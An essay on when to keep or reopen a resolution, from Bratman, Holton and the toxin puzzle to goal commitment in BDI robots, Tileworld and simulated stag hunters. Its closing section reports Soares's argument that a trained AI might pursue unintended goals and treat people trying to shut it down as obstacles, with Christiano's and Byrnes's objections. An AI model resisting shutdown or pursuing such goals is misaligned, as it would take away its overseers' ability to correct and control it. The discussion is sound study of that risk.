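Bratman's account of habits was mainly about new information, but temptation usually brings none. He later discussed Ann, who likes a beer with dinner and a good book afterwards. She knows she can't concentrate on the book if she has more than one beer, and before dinner she prefers to have one and then read. She also knows that once she has drunk the first, she will briefly prefer a second, and that after dinner she will prefer the book again.

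In his lecture notes *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) describes two simple policies for Ann and finds fault with both. She could plan to do only what she expects to prefer when the time comes, which philosophers call sophistication. But she knows she will prefer a second beer, so she can't plan to stop at one. Or she could follow whatever she preferred when she made the plan. She would then stop at one, but her view at dinner would count for nothing, as if she were a machine locked into its program.

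Bratman's own proposal, in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (2009), is a no-regret test. A person should keep to a plan she now prefers to abandon if, at the end of the plan, she would be glad to have kept to it and would regret having abandoned it. Ann meets both conditions. So does the student at seven on Thursday, as long as she thinks about exam day and not about Friday morning, when she may still be pleased about a good match.

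Holton objects with the case of Yuri, who has fallen in love with both Tonia and Lara. He vows lasting commitment to whichever woman he is with, then spends time with the other. All three can see that he ought to choose one and stay with her. If Yuri is contented by nature, he will be happy with either woman and won't regret leaving the other. If he is discontented by nature, he will regret whichever choice he makes. Either way he fails the test, though he has good reason to stick to a choice. A student who would be equally happy studying law or medicine is in a similar position if she switches every time she meets someone from the other department.

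Yuri would regret a lifetime of switching, as Bratman might point out, but on any given day he is deciding about only one switch, which he might never regret. The no-regret test therefore works best for someone whose preference will settle again, like Ann, and poorly for someone choosing between equal options. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) offers a different counterexample and concludes that what matters is whether the person can trust herself. On that account, she takes the view of a still later self, who looks back on how the self who acted treated the self who decided.

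The test also has a practical weakness. The student has to predict her regret when the game is most attractive, and the temptation that can make her think playing is best can also make her think she won't regret it later.

### Holton's rules for resolutions

Holton gives rules for resolutions that don't depend on regret, which Bruxvoort (2023), in *Resolution and Resolve*, quotes. People should tend to leave a resolution alone when they face the very temptations they made it to overcome, or when their judgement is worse than it was when they made it. They should tend to reconsider in any of these situations:

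- their reasons for making the resolution no longer hold
- circumstances differ in some important way from what they expected
- they made an important mistake in their original reasoning

By these rules, the student reconsiders if the department cancels the exam, if she learns she can bring her notes into it, or if she discovers she has been working from last year's syllabus. Wanting to play is not a reason to reconsider, because she made the resolution to resist that desire.

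Bratman and Holton agree about ordinary intentions but, as Ginet explains, they disagree about resolutions when there is no new information. Holton thinks the ordinary approach still works, because a general habit of not reconsidering without new information is good to have and supports keeping the resolution. This approach is also sensible for Yuri, who would do better with a tendency to stay put whether or not he would regret leaving.

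The dispute is partly about what Bratman calls the linking principle, that nobody should form an intention she believes she ought to revise when the time comes. Holton points out that this can be read in two ways. The stronger reading rules out any intention that a person would rationally revise *if* she reconsidered it. But the student knows on Sunday that if she reconsiders at seven she will probably decide to play, so on this reading she couldn't resolve to study. Holton therefore prefers a weaker principle, which rules out only intentions that a person *ought* to reconsider and revise. It allows the student's resolution, because she ought not to reconsider it at seven.

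The philosopher Sarah Paul doubts that anyone can stay in the state of mind Holton describes. The student has to believe that the choice is up to her and remember her reasons for studying, which now look weak, yet not see whether to study as an open question. In a passage that Bruxvoort quotes, Paul calls this "bordering on bad faith". The student might do better to admit at seven that the plan may need changing and put off reconsidering it until Saturday morning.

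Postponing reconsideration also helps when Holton's rules conflict. Suppose a student who plans to study on Thursday night reads at seven that the department has halved the exam's weight. Circumstances have changed, so she should reconsider, but she is also tempted to skip studying and her judgement is poor. She loses very little by studying that night and rethinking her plan on Saturday.

### The toxin puzzle

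In 1983 Gregory Kavka published a puzzle that shows how far these theories differ. A billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if at midnight tonight she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A machine that can read her mind will check her intention at midnight, and if she has it, the money will be in her account by morning. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

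If a day's illness is as bad for her as losing $1,000, the possible results are:

| What she does | Result |
|---|---|
| Never intends to drink | $0 |
| Intends to drink, and drinks | $999,000 |
| Intends to drink, and then doesn't | $1,000,000 |

She would like the last result, but she can foresee that by the afternoon she will have no reason to drink. If she expects to change her mind, it is hard to see how she could really intend at midnight to drink.

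Bratman thinks the person in Kavka's toxin puzzle should not drink the toxin. By his linking principle, she therefore can't rationally form the intention to drink it. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* (Rudy-Hiller, 2019) notes that philosophers still dispute exactly what stops her. A popular answer is that she can't form the intention because drinking would be irrational, but *On the Rationalist Solution to Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (2009) argues that this answer fails.

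Edward McClennen thinks she should intend to drink and then do it, which he calls resolute choice. Someone with a policy of following through on such plans would get the million, while someone who always reconsiders would get nothing. McClennen treats the case as a problem of cooperation between the woman at midnight and the same woman the next afternoon. He uses Bratman's own argument against him: if habits can be justified because they help a person coordinate with her later self, then so can this one, which gets her a million dollars. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, he wants plans that a person can defend both when she makes them and when she carries them out.

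David Gauthier reaches a similar conclusion using a different comparison. In a passage quoted in Mintoff's *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (2022), he says that a commitment can be rational even if carrying it out is worse than the alternative at the time. It must leave the agent better off than she would have been, in his words, "had I not made any commitment". In the toxin case, $999,000 is better than nothing, so she should drink.

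Gauthier also holds, as MacIntosh (2022) reports in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing*, that acting on an intention is never rational if it leaves a person worse off than if she had never formed it. Suppose the student threatens to drop out of a group project, which would hurt her own grade, unless a classmate does his share. He ignores her. If she now drops out, she ends up worse off than if she had said nothing, so by Gauthier's rule she should stay.

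Bratman replies to McClennen that a reflective person can see in the afternoon that drinking the toxin would do her no good, and she has no reason to distrust that judgement. Drinking it anyway would be the habit-worship that Smart warned against. The no-regret test supports the same conclusion, because she won't regret leaving the toxin alone.

Ginet explains well why someone can reject resolute choice and still keep ordinary resolutions. On Sunday the student expects that changing her mind on Thursday would be a mistake, so she hopes she won't reconsider. The woman with the toxin has no such hope, because at midnight she expects that she would be right to change her mind the next day. Holton's rules leave the toxin case less settled. The woman's reason for the resolution is gone by the afternoon, which favours reconsidering, but she knew beforehand that it would be.

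McClennen's supporters can reply that Bratman's reasonable woman is a million dollars poorer. This objection is serious wherever people gain by being predictable. Two students might agree that one will explain statistics this week and the other will edit an essay next week. Once the second student understands the statistics, she gains nothing by editing the essay unless she cares about fairness or wants help again. Someone who could be relied on to follow through would get more offers like this. But studying for an exam doesn't need resolute choice, because the reward comes from doing the work, not from intending to do it.

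### Can a resolution protect itself?

Holton takes a resolution to consist of an intention to act and a further intention not to abandon it. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, argues that the further intention is no safer than the one it protects. Her argument follows the temptation step by step:

1. The game makes it seem to the student that she has a reason to play.
2. She can't sensibly break her resolution without meaning to, so she also seems to have a reason to intend to play.
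3. She can't sensibly intend both to play and to study, so she seems to have a reason to drop her intention to study.
4. The sensible way to drop it is to reconsider it.
5. She can't sensibly reconsider it while still intending not to, so she seems to have a reason to drop that further intention too, and therefore to reconsider it.

At each step the apparent reason is as strong as before. If the desire to play was strong enough to threaten her intention to study, it will also threaten a second intention meant to protect the first.

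Liberman instead proposes that a resolution combines an intention to act with a *desire* not to reconsider. People often fail to act on a desire without being irrational, so the argument breaks down at step 5. The student can have an apparent reason to reconsider and still want not to. Desires also vary in strength, which helps explain why a resolution to finish a degree is firmer than one to read *Don Quixote*.

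Bruxvoort replies that a desire is an odd thing to rely on, since temptation works by overwhelming desires. Liberman thinks this desire will survive because it has separate support from the student's wish to be someone who carries out her plans. But Bruxvoort points out that she can be such a person without keeping every resolution, and with the game in front of her she may decide to make tonight an exception.

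Liberman's argument shows that the further intention comes under pressure, but not that it must give way, and she accepts that such resolutions sometimes hold. Holton could add that the student knew on Sunday that playing would look reasonable on Thursday, so she learns nothing new when it does. But she has to remember this at seven on Thursday, when it may seem less important than it did on Sunday.

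Bruxvoort would rather people trained themselves not to be tempted. Someone who wants to take up running might listen to her favourite dance music on the way and notice how clear her head feels afterwards, until she wants to run for its own sake. Bruxvoort calls the resulting virtue "resolve", which is different from Ainslie's idea of seeing one choice as part of a series. Her advice fits the finding that people with high trait self-control report weaker conflicts between their desires and goals. But training takes time, and the student has only six weeks. Bruxvoort accepts that people may have to ignore temptations in the short run. Training also doesn't help anyone decide when to stop, and a student who has learned to love a subject may find it harder to leave when she should.

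None of these proposals helps with a failure that Schwenkler describes in *How Temptation Works* (2024). He decides to finish a section of a paper before teaching at noon, but he spends the morning answering emails, going for coffee, reformatting his bibliography and staring at his bookshelf, and writes almost nothing. He tells himself that each thing is only a short break or has to be done at some point. He never reopens his decision, so refusing to reconsider it would not help him. This can happen because "work on the paper" leaves open what counts as working. The student can reduce the risk by deciding to finish the exercises for chapter three by nine, which leaves her less room for excuses.

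### Counting what is already gone

People can also stick with a goal for too long. In the fishing game, players held on to half-filled nets when switching would have been better. A few patients with damage to one part of the prefrontal cortex did this less. Outside the laboratory, people often persist because of what they have already spent.

In economics, a sunk cost is time or money that a person can't get back. It should make no difference to her choice, since it is gone whatever she does. In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer sold season tickets for a university theatre and gave some buyers, chosen at random, an unexpected discount. Over the first half of the season, people who had paid full price went to an average of about 4.1 plays, and people who had received a discount went to about 3.3. The difference had faded by the second half.

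The sunk-cost effect is not always so clear. Nadine Ketel and colleagues (2016) gave random discounts to students who had signed up for extra tutorials. Overall, paying more did little to make students attend. It did increase attendance among students whose answers to hypothetical questions had suggested they were prone to the sunk-cost fallacy.

*A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (Eyster, Li and Ridout, 2021) proposes that people want their past choices to make sense, even the mistaken ones, and that this affects what they choose next. A student who has paid £150 for a poor revision course may keep attending because leaving would mean admitting that she wasted the money.

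Past work should count in the decision to continue only so far as it reduces what is left to do. Such progress is easy to confuse with sunk costs, which should not count. Suppose the student has studied for thirty evenings and needs ten more, and passing is worth twenty evenings of work to her. She should carry on, because ten more evenings will get her something worth twenty. But if she finds that she has been studying the wrong syllabus and needs thirty-five more evenings, she should stop, even though she has put in the same thirty.

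Bratman's habits can look like the sunk cost fallacy, since they too let an old decision affect a new one. But a person who honours sunk costs is trying to make up for the past, while Bratman's habits are justified only if they save time and help people keep to their plans.

### Grit and the evidence of failure

Sometimes the student is losing hope, though nothing else tempts her. She has failed two mock exams and wonders if she is wasting her time. Jennifer Morton and Sarah Paul argue in *Grit* (2019) that people often give up on long projects because they lose hope. They think a person with grit demands more evidence than others would before concluding that she will fail. She doesn't ignore setbacks or pretend that they went well.

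Suppose a student starts with a 25% chance of failing an exam, and that people who will fail it are twice as likely to fail any given mock exam as people who will pass. Each failed mock then doubles the odds that she will fail the real exam. Her chance of failing rises to 40% after one failed mock, 57% after two, 73% after three and 84% after four. She gives up after two if she concludes that she will fail as soon as it is more likely than not, and after four if she waits until the chance is over 80%.

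This assumes that reasonable people can differ over how much evidence they need before drawing a conclusion. A critic who thinks the evidence allows only one answer will say the student should believe the odds and then decide whether the exam is worth attempting. She could sensibly keep studying with a 43% chance of passing if a pass is valuable enough. Morton and Paul can answer that people find it hard to put in months of work once they have concluded that they will probably fail, so drawing that conclusion early may cause the failure.

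Morton and Paul don't recommend grit to everyone. They argue that under severe scarcity it may be irrational to demand so much evidence before giving up a goal. A student with savings can recover if she finds out late that she was wrong to persist, but one who works nights to pay rent may not be able to.

### Giving up and starting something else

Psychologists who study giving up usually ask people how easily they let go of goals they can't reach, and how easily they find new ones. Meaghan Barlow, Carsten Wrosch and Jennifer McGrath (2020) combined 31 samples and found that people who let go more easily had a slightly better quality of life (a correlation of 0.08). Finding new goals easily was more strongly linked to quality of life (0.19). But in groups at risk of depression, people who let go more easily had more depressive symptoms.

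In 2025, Hugh Riddell and colleagues published a larger meta-analysis, covering more than 200 studies. They also linked letting go of blocked goals to less distress, and found benefits in taking up new ones. So if the student drops this course, she may do better to choose another.

These correlations are small, and most of the studies can't show which came first. People who are already doing well may find it easier to move on. The questionnaires are also about goals that people have had to give up, so the student can't use them to judge whether her own goal has reached that point.

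### Tests for reopening a decision

The theories disagree most about rare cases like the toxin puzzle. For everyday decisions, they support a few questions the student can ask herself.

| Question | What to do | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the goal still possible, and do her reasons for it still hold? | If not, reopen the decision. | Bratman and Holton |
| Has anything changed except that she wants what she expected to want? | If not, leave it closed. | Holton |
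| Is it obvious that rethinking would gain more than it costs her and the people relying on her? | If so, reopen it, unless she has reason to distrust her judgement. | Bratman |
| At the end, would she be glad to have kept going and sorry to have stopped? | If both, keep going. | Bratman |
| Ignoring what she has spent, is the goal worth the work that remains? | If not, reopen it. | The standard economic view of sunk costs |
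| Has she seen as much evidence of failure as she decided beforehand to require? | If so, reopen it. | Morton and Paul's account of grit |

She should ask most of these questions on a Saturday morning rather than at seven in the evening, because her answers depend on her judgement at the time. It also helps to set the limit for the last question before the results come in. If she decides in week one that four failed mocks will make her reconsider, she can't lower the number to two on a bad evening or raise it to six out of pride.

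She can reopen the decision without giving up. After a fourth failed mock exam, she might ask her tutor if she can take the real one in the autumn. She could then keep the chapters she has learned and spend the rest of the term on a course she is more likely to pass.

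## Designing a machine that commits to a goal

Someone who programs a robot has to decide in advance what rule it will follow for reopening a decision, whereas the student can work this out as she goes along. In the late 1980s, AI researchers turned to Bratman's theory of intention for help with writing such rules.

A machine needs time to decide what to do. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, pointed out that most planning programs worked out a complete plan before acting, as if nothing would change in the meantime. Decision theorists described an agent that picks the best available action at every moment, but no real machine can do that much calculation instantly. If a robot spends a minute comparing two routes, someone may have locked a door on the better one before it sets off.

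A program with a belief-desire-intention design keeps separate records of what it believes, what it wants to bring about and what it has decided to do. Rao and Georgeff (1995) illustrated this design with software that works out the order in which aircraft should land while conditions keep changing.

### Filtering out new options

Bratman and his co-authors illustrate their design with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie has to fix a blank screen. Rosie assumes that the picture tube has burned out, decides to replace it and brings a new tube.

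Rosie's plan is partial, so a component called the means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill it in. Another, the opportunity analyser, proposes new options when something in the surroundings changes. A compatibility filter removes any of these options that conflict with what Rosie already intends. Rosie then weighs the remaining options against each other in the deliberation process.

The filter has to be much quicker than deliberation or it saves no time. It might just check whether two jobs overlap in time. A check that rough will let through some options that conflict and block some that don't.

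A robot that never looked at a conflicting option would be dangerous or useless, so the design includes an override. This is a list of conditions under which Rosie considers a conflicting option anyway, such as the discovery of a much cheaper repair. Bratman and colleagues call the robot cautious when a conflicting option triggers the override and bold when it doesn't. They describe six cases:

| What Rosie finds on arrival | What Rosie does | Did that pay? |
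|---|---|---|
| Someone has turned the contrast down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, it saves a new tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Reconsiders at length and repairs it, which is slightly better | No, the thinking cost more than it gained |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders, then replaces it as planned | No, the thinking changed nothing |
| A spare tube, worse than the one it brought | Ignores the spare | Yes |
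| A slightly better spare, and comparing them would be easy | Ignores the spare | No |
| A slightly better spare, but comparing them would hold up important work | Ignores the spare | Yes |

In the last case, Rosie fits the worse tube. It would have chosen the better one if it had stopped to think, but it still does the right thing. Bratman says the same of a person who sensibly keeps a plan she would have dropped if she had thought again.

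No designer can make the override right every time. To reconsider only when it will help, Rosie would need the result of its deliberation in advance, and then it could skip deliberating and take the new option. So the designer has to choose which kind of error to risk. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should reconsider its plan whenever another repair is possible. If the tubes are nearly the same, it should fit the one it brought. Bratman and colleagues suggest that a robot might eventually adjust the override itself, making it harder to trigger after too much fruitless deliberation and easier after too many missed opportunities.

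Smart's complaint about rule-worship may have less force for machines. Bratman limited his theory of people's habits to answer it, but he conjectured that a robot's designer might reasonably judge the robot's habits purely by their overall results.

### When may a machine drop its goal?

The override determines when Rosie thinks again, but a designer also needs to specify what would justify giving up. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), defined commitment by the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. Their central idea is the persistent goal, which Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, set out in a form close to this:

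P-GOAL(x, p) = CHOOSE(x, LATER p) and BEL(x, not p) and BEFORE[ BEL(x, p) or BEL(x, never p), not CHOOSE(x, LATER p) ]

An agent has a persistent goal p if it has chosen a future in which p is true, believes p is not true yet, and won't give up that choice until it believes that p is true or never will be. A robot with a persistent goal of delivering a parcel therefore can't drop the goal just because the trip is dull or the battery is low. Cohen and Levesque also allowed a weaker commitment, which the agent may drop under further conditions that the designer specifies.

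They then defined intending to do something as having a persistent goal of doing it right after believing that one is about to do it. This definition handles Chisholm's example of a nephew who wanted to kill his uncle and ran him over by accident. The nephew did not believe he was about to kill his uncle, so he did not carry out his intention.

Munindar Singh pointed out in 1992 that the definition has strange consequences. Suppose a robot has a persistent goal that it will rain. Cohen and Levesque assumed that no agent keeps a goal forever, so the robot must eventually drop this one. It can do that only once it believes that it has rained or that it never will. If the robot never comes to believe that rain is impossible, and its beliefs about rain are always correct, then it must eventually rain, even if the robot does nothing. Creel and colleagues tried to fix this by also assuming that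 an agent can't put off acting on a commitment indefinitely.

Singh also noticed that an agent couldn't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because it would have to believe it had not just done what it had just done. Creel and colleagues solve this by tying each action to an expected result. For example, a lumberjack can swing the axe the same way twice but intend a deeper cut the second time.

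### Three kinds of commitment

Cohen and Levesque built intention out of choice and belief. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, sided with Bratman and made it a separate state, on a level with beliefs and goals. By goals they meant desires that the agent has chosen, that are consistent with each other and that it believes it can achieve. Because intention was separate, they could vary how firmly an agent held its intentions without changing anything else, and they defined three kinds of commitment:

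- A **blindly committed** agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded.
- A **single-minded** agent keeps it until it believes it has succeeded or no longer believes success is possible.
- An **open-minded** agent keeps it until it believes it has succeeded or the intended result is no longer one of its goals.

Suppose a robot is taking a parcel to an office across town.

| What happens | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
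|---|---|---|---|
| The robot hands over the parcel | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| A lorry crushes the parcel | Carries on | Stops | Stops |
| The sender cancels, so delivery is no longer a goal | Carries on | Carries on | Stops |
| It passes a more valuable job, but its goals stay the same | Carries on | Carries on | Carries on |

The open-minded robot stops when the lorry crushes the parcel because an agent in this theory can't have a goal that it believes is impossible. In Rao and Georgeff's system an agent's intentions must be among its goals, so the blind robot, which can't give up its intention to deliver the parcel, has to go on believing that it can.

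An agent can also combine these kinds of commitment, and Rao and Georgeff single out one that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Such a robot would turn back if the sender cancelled, but once it had chosen the ramp over the lift, it would not reconsider while the ramp was usable. Single-minded commitment became a widely accepted standard for this kind of software.

For a person, single-minded commitment would be too rigid. A single-minded student would go on studying for an exam that no longer counted towards her degree, as long as she could still sit it. Open-minded commitment seems more sensible because it would let her stop once studying was no longer her goal. But it would also let her stop if the sight of the game at seven made playing her goal for the evening instead. A student would need her will when revising her goals, but Rao and Georgeff left open how an agent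 should do that.

### Bold and cautious robots in Tileworld

These definitions don't show how much commitment a machine should have. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* had left the override to the designer's judgement, and Martha Pollack soon helped to build a simulation for testing it. *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990) describes a robot in a world that changes unpredictably, both of which researchers could adjust. The hypothesis was that the best way for a robot to manage its thinking would depend on the kind of world it was in.

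Kinny and Georgeff's *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991) tested commitment in a simplified setting. A robot moved around a grid with obstacles, and holes appeared and disappeared at random. The robot scored points by reaching a hole before the hole vanished. Kinny and Georgeff measured its score as a share of all available points.

They varied how many steps a robot took before planning again. A cautious robot replanned after every step, a bold one carried out its whole plan first, and another replanned every few steps. They also varied how fast the world changed relative to the robot's speed, and how long planning took.

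Every robot did worse as the world changed faster. In a slow world the bold robot did well, since the cautious one spent much of its time confirming plans that were still good. In a fast world the cautious robot could do better if planning was quick, because it soon noticed when a hole had disappeared. When planning took a long time, the bold robot generally did better.

A simple model shows why the two factors interact. Suppose there is always a hole 12 steps away and each step takes a second. The bold robot plans once, then walks all 12 steps even if the hole vanishes. The cautious robot plans before every step and turns to another hole as soon as its target vanishes. Holes last 100 seconds on average in the slow world and 10 seconds in the fast one, however long they have already been there. This gives the following number of holes reached per 1,000 seconds:

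| | Bold | Cautious | Plans once, but stops if the hole vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow world, planning takes 1 second | 68 | 37 | 72 |
| Fast world, planning takes 1 second | 21 | 10 | 37 |
| Slow world, planning takes 0.1 seconds | 73 | 71 | 78 |
| Fast world, planning takes 0.1 seconds | 25 | 36 | 42 |

With slow planning, the cautious robot takes 24 seconds to reach a hole and the bold one takes 13. The cautious robot notices when a hole has vanished, but this doesn't make up for how often it arrives too late. With fast planning, both robots take about the same time, so their results depend on whether they waste steps on holes that have gone.

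The robot in the last column does best throughout. Kinny and Georgeff similarly found that bold robots did better if they replanned when their target vanished, and that replanning when a nearer hole appeared also helped. So the most effective robots were committed by default and reconsidered when something relevant happened, which is close to what Bratman and Holton recommend for people. Later experiments in a richer version of Tileworld replicated the benefit of filtering, but how much it helped depended considerably on the environment.

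The model makes the robot in the last column look better than it should, because the robot notices instantly that the hole has gone. In a real building, finding out whether anything relevant has changed may take most of the robot's effort. Tileworld also leaves out one of Bratman's two reasons for having intentions. The robot is alone, so no one else relies on it to do what it planned.

### Hunters that ignore costs and benefits

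In 2026 Huang, Ling and colleagues, in *Modeling Decision-Making with Will for Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, studied commitment in groups. They define will as a mechanism that keeps pursuing a goal while ignoring local changes in costs and benefits. An ordinary "rational" agent in their model tries to maximise its total reward and keeps recalculating how to do so. A willed agent takes whichever action is expected to leave it closest to its target:

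action = the one that minimises the expected value of D(next state)

Here D is the distance from a state to the nearest target state. Rewards don't appear in the rule. If a willed agent is hunting a stag six squares away, it moves to a square five away and then to one four away, even if it passes a hare it could catch at once. When it reaches the stag it stays there, because any move would take it further away.

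The stag hunt is a standard puzzle about cooperation. A hunter can catch a hare alone, but catching a stag takes a group. Hunters do best if enough of them go after a stag together, and anyone who tries without enough help gets nothing. Suppose a hare is worth 1, and going after a stag is worth 4 times the share of the population that does so. Hunting stags is then worth more only if more than 25% of people do it. If everyone starts by hunting hares, nobody has a reason to switch. But if 30% are willed stag hunters, everyone else gains by joining them. If only 20% are, reaching 25% still takes luck, but less than it would without them.

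The result depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rational agents exploit the willed cooperators. In a snowdrift game, where an agent benefits from cooperating only while few others do, the rational agents usually reduce their cooperation by as much as the willed ones contribute, so total cooperation doesn't change.

Huang and colleagues then simulated 20 hunters on a 20-by-20 grid with 3 stags and 20 hares. Each hunter could catch one animal, and a share of a stag was worth five hares. The rational hunters guessed what the others were after from their movements, imagined 15 ways the hunt might go and chose the most promising animal. The effect of adding willed stag hunters depended on how many hunters it took to catch a stag:

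| Hunters needed | Effect of more willed stag hunters on the group's payoff |
|---|---|
| 2 | Lowers it |
| 3 or 4 | A few raise it, but too many lower it |
| 5 or 6 | Raises it steadily, with the largest gains |
| 7 or more | No improvement until there are enough of them |

When two hunters were enough to catch an animal, the rational hunters could organise themselves, and a willed hunter, who wouldn't switch to another animal, got in the way. Short hunts needed more willed hunters than long ones, because the rational hunters had less time to work out what the others were doing.

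Those hunters were in willed mode either for the whole hunt or not at all. To study the cases in between, Huang and colleagues gave each hunter a will strength from −1 to 1. The size of this number is the fraction of the hunt that the hunter spends in willed mode before it starts calculating, and the sign sets the target. In a ten-step hunt, a hunter with a strength of 0.5 heads for a stag for five steps and then does whatever looks best. A hunter with a strength of −0.5 spends the first five steps heading for a hare instead.

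When all hunters had the same will strength and a hunt lasted ten steps, a strength of about 0.5 worked best for stags that took between three and seven hunters to catch. Hunters with a stronger will were too slow to switch to a stag that others were about to catch. When a stag took only two hunters, groups with a strength above 0.4 did worse than purely rational ones. When it took eight or more, hunters who insisted on stags did worse than those who settled for hares. Will directed at hares never improved the results.

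Mixed groups could do better still. Where stags were feasible, the best combination Huang and colleagues found included both very strong-willed hunters and flexible ones. The strong-willed hunters gave the others something to gather around, but earned less than the flexible hunters at most levels of difficulty. So a group may benefit from having stubborn members even if each of them would do better by being more flexible.

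### Does deciding once beat deciding continually?

In a final experiment, the hunters chose their own targets. Some planned at every step, some for part of the time, and some only once, at the start. Catching a stag took four hunters. When the stag reward was 50, hunters who planned once achieved 0.78 of the possible payoff, compared with 0.72 for those who planned at every step. When the reward was 10, they achieved 0.51, compared with 0.61.

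Huang and colleagues take the first result as support for McClennen's resolute choice, the policy of deciding once and then following through, but their evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. They compared seven ways of planning less with continual planning at two levels of reward, and only one of the fourteen comparisons shows a clear advantage for planning less. Hunters who planned for half or a fifth of the time did no better than continual planners at either reward, so the benefit doesn't grow steadily as hunters reconsider less. Resolute choice is also mainly about plans that a person will have good reason to abandon, like drinking Kavka's toxin, whereas a hunter who waits by a stag may well be better off for it.

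The rational hunters are not very good planners either. They imagine only 15 futures, and they assume that every other hunter is heading for one fixed animal. Willed hunters do this, but rational ones often don't, because they keep changing their minds. Will may therefore help partly because it makes the planners' assumption true. This partly agrees with Huang and colleagues, who think the main value of will is that it makes an agent predictable. They could test how much of the benefit depends on the assumption by letting the planners allow for other hunters changing target and seeing whether willed hunters still help.

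### Commitment with nothing to overcome

These machines have something in common with a person who keeps to a goal. Rosie treats a settled question as closed and fills in a partial plan. The Tileworld robots show that an agent with limited time can gain by reconsidering less often, so persistence need not be a human quirk. The stag hunters show that an agent's persistence can also benefit others.

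The distance rule is a cruder form of persistence than Bratman's. In the hunts, distance is the number of squares to the animal, so a willed hunter would stop at a wall if going round it meant stepping away from the stag. A student who takes an evening off to recover from flu moves away from her goal temporarily in order to reach it. To do that, she has to keep the goal fixed while still thinking about how to reach it. Rosie can do this, but a willed hunter can't.

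None of these machines has to resist temptation. Rosie has no urge to fit a spare tube that it ignores, and a willed hunter isn't tempted by the hare because it doesn't calculate what the hare is worth. A designer can also require behavior that researchers who study people have to explain. Rao and Georgeff, for example, include an axiom that an agent who intends a simple action now will do it, which rules out a student who fully intends to pick up her book but picks up the controller instead. Another of their axioms forbids putting off an intention forever.

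A designer could give a robot something more like temptation by having it discount rewards hyperbolically, as Ainslie thinks people do. The evening before, the robot would prefer to study, like the student, but when the time came it would prefer to play. If it deliberated again at seven, it would play, so its filter would now be protecting it from its own later preferences. But if the override allowed any option that looked better than the current plan, it would allow the game. The designer would have to add something like Holton's rule that an expected change of preference is no reason to reconsider.

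Even then the robot would keep its resolution without a struggle, because nothing in it could weaken the rule. To make it more like the student, the designer would have to let the temptation compete with the rule for control, as the written word competes with the ink colour in the Stroop model. The temptation would then sometimes override the rule. Engineers have good reason not to build delivery robots that way, but trained language-model agents may have such conflicts even though nobody designed them in.

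## Whether trained AI systems hold a goal as people do

Any persistence a language model has comes from its training, not from a filter or an override that developers write into it. They train it to predict text and then reward it for following instructions and finishing tasks. Once they connect it to tools such as a web browser, it becomes an agent. Its operator usually states the goal in a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before everything else the agent reads.

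People were arguing about whether such agents would have anything like a will before there were agents good enough to test.

### Reflexes first, planning later

In *Willpower, Human and Machine* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Scott Alexander suggested that AI systems might suffer from weakness of will for the same reason people do. Animals evolved simple reflexes, such as growing or moving towards light, long before any of them could plan. Alexander thinks a planning part of the human mind now competes with these older instincts, and that which one wins depends partly on built-in rules and partly on which has worked better in the past. He admits he doesn't know how true this is.

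Training could produce the same order. The usual method, gradient descent, adjusts a model's internal numbers a little at a time to improve its performance. Suppose a model first learns a shortcut that works 70% of the time, then the beginnings of a planner that works 40% of the time. The model will do best if the shortcut stays in control. If the planner later reaches 90%, further training should shift control to it, but only in the kinds of situations that training covers. In an unfamiliar situation, the shortcut might still take over.

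Alexander was replying to a common picture of dangerous AI, in which a machine directs every action towards one goal. He expected such machines eventually, but thought weak-willed ones might come first.

### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, argues that an AI can't become good at long tasks while remaining weak-willed. He reasons that a long task in the real world brings surprises that no initial plan can cover, so an agent that finishes reliably must keep returning to the same target instead of chasing something new at each surprise.

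He calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about what goes on inside the machine. Nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and loaded itself with apples.

Soares adds, with less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers intended. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but they ended up wanting good food, warmth and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. A trained AI might likewise pursue a mixture of things that merely accompanied success in training. If so, its skill at getting round obstacles would become dangerous, because people trying to shut it down would be obstacles too.

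Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on the essay. Suppose someone asks a model for the best next step towards X, carries it out, reports what happened and asks again. The model and its operator together keep returning to X, so by Soares's definition the combined system wants X. But the operator can replace X with Y, and the model will help with that. The arguments that AI is dangerous depend on a want that people can't change or test for, and Christiano thought Soares had switched between these two meanings of "want".

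Others in the discussion defended Soares by considering the model together with the people operating it, rather than the model alone. They argued that as problems get harder, the person in the loop becomes a bottleneck, so operators will let the system deal with more obstacles by itself. That is a good reason to expect more persistent systems, but it doesn't show that their targets will be hard to change, which was Christiano's point.

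Steven Byrnes reviewed the essay about a year later, for a vote on the best posts of 2023. He accepted that competence at long tasks and wanting go together, but denied that disaster follows. An AI could want to finish a long project and also want to act with integrity, and the second want could outweigh the first. People are often like this, as with the student who wants to pass her exam but wouldn't steal the paper. Byrnes also thought that developers might build the long-term want so that it didn't extend to turning on them, or might keep people involved instead of building such agents.

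### How long a task can agents finish now?

In 2023 Soares could assume that AI did badly at long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, still found that agents often had the skill for single steps but struggled to string many together. METR expresses ability as a 50% time horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The best agents in early 2025 had a horizon of about one hour.

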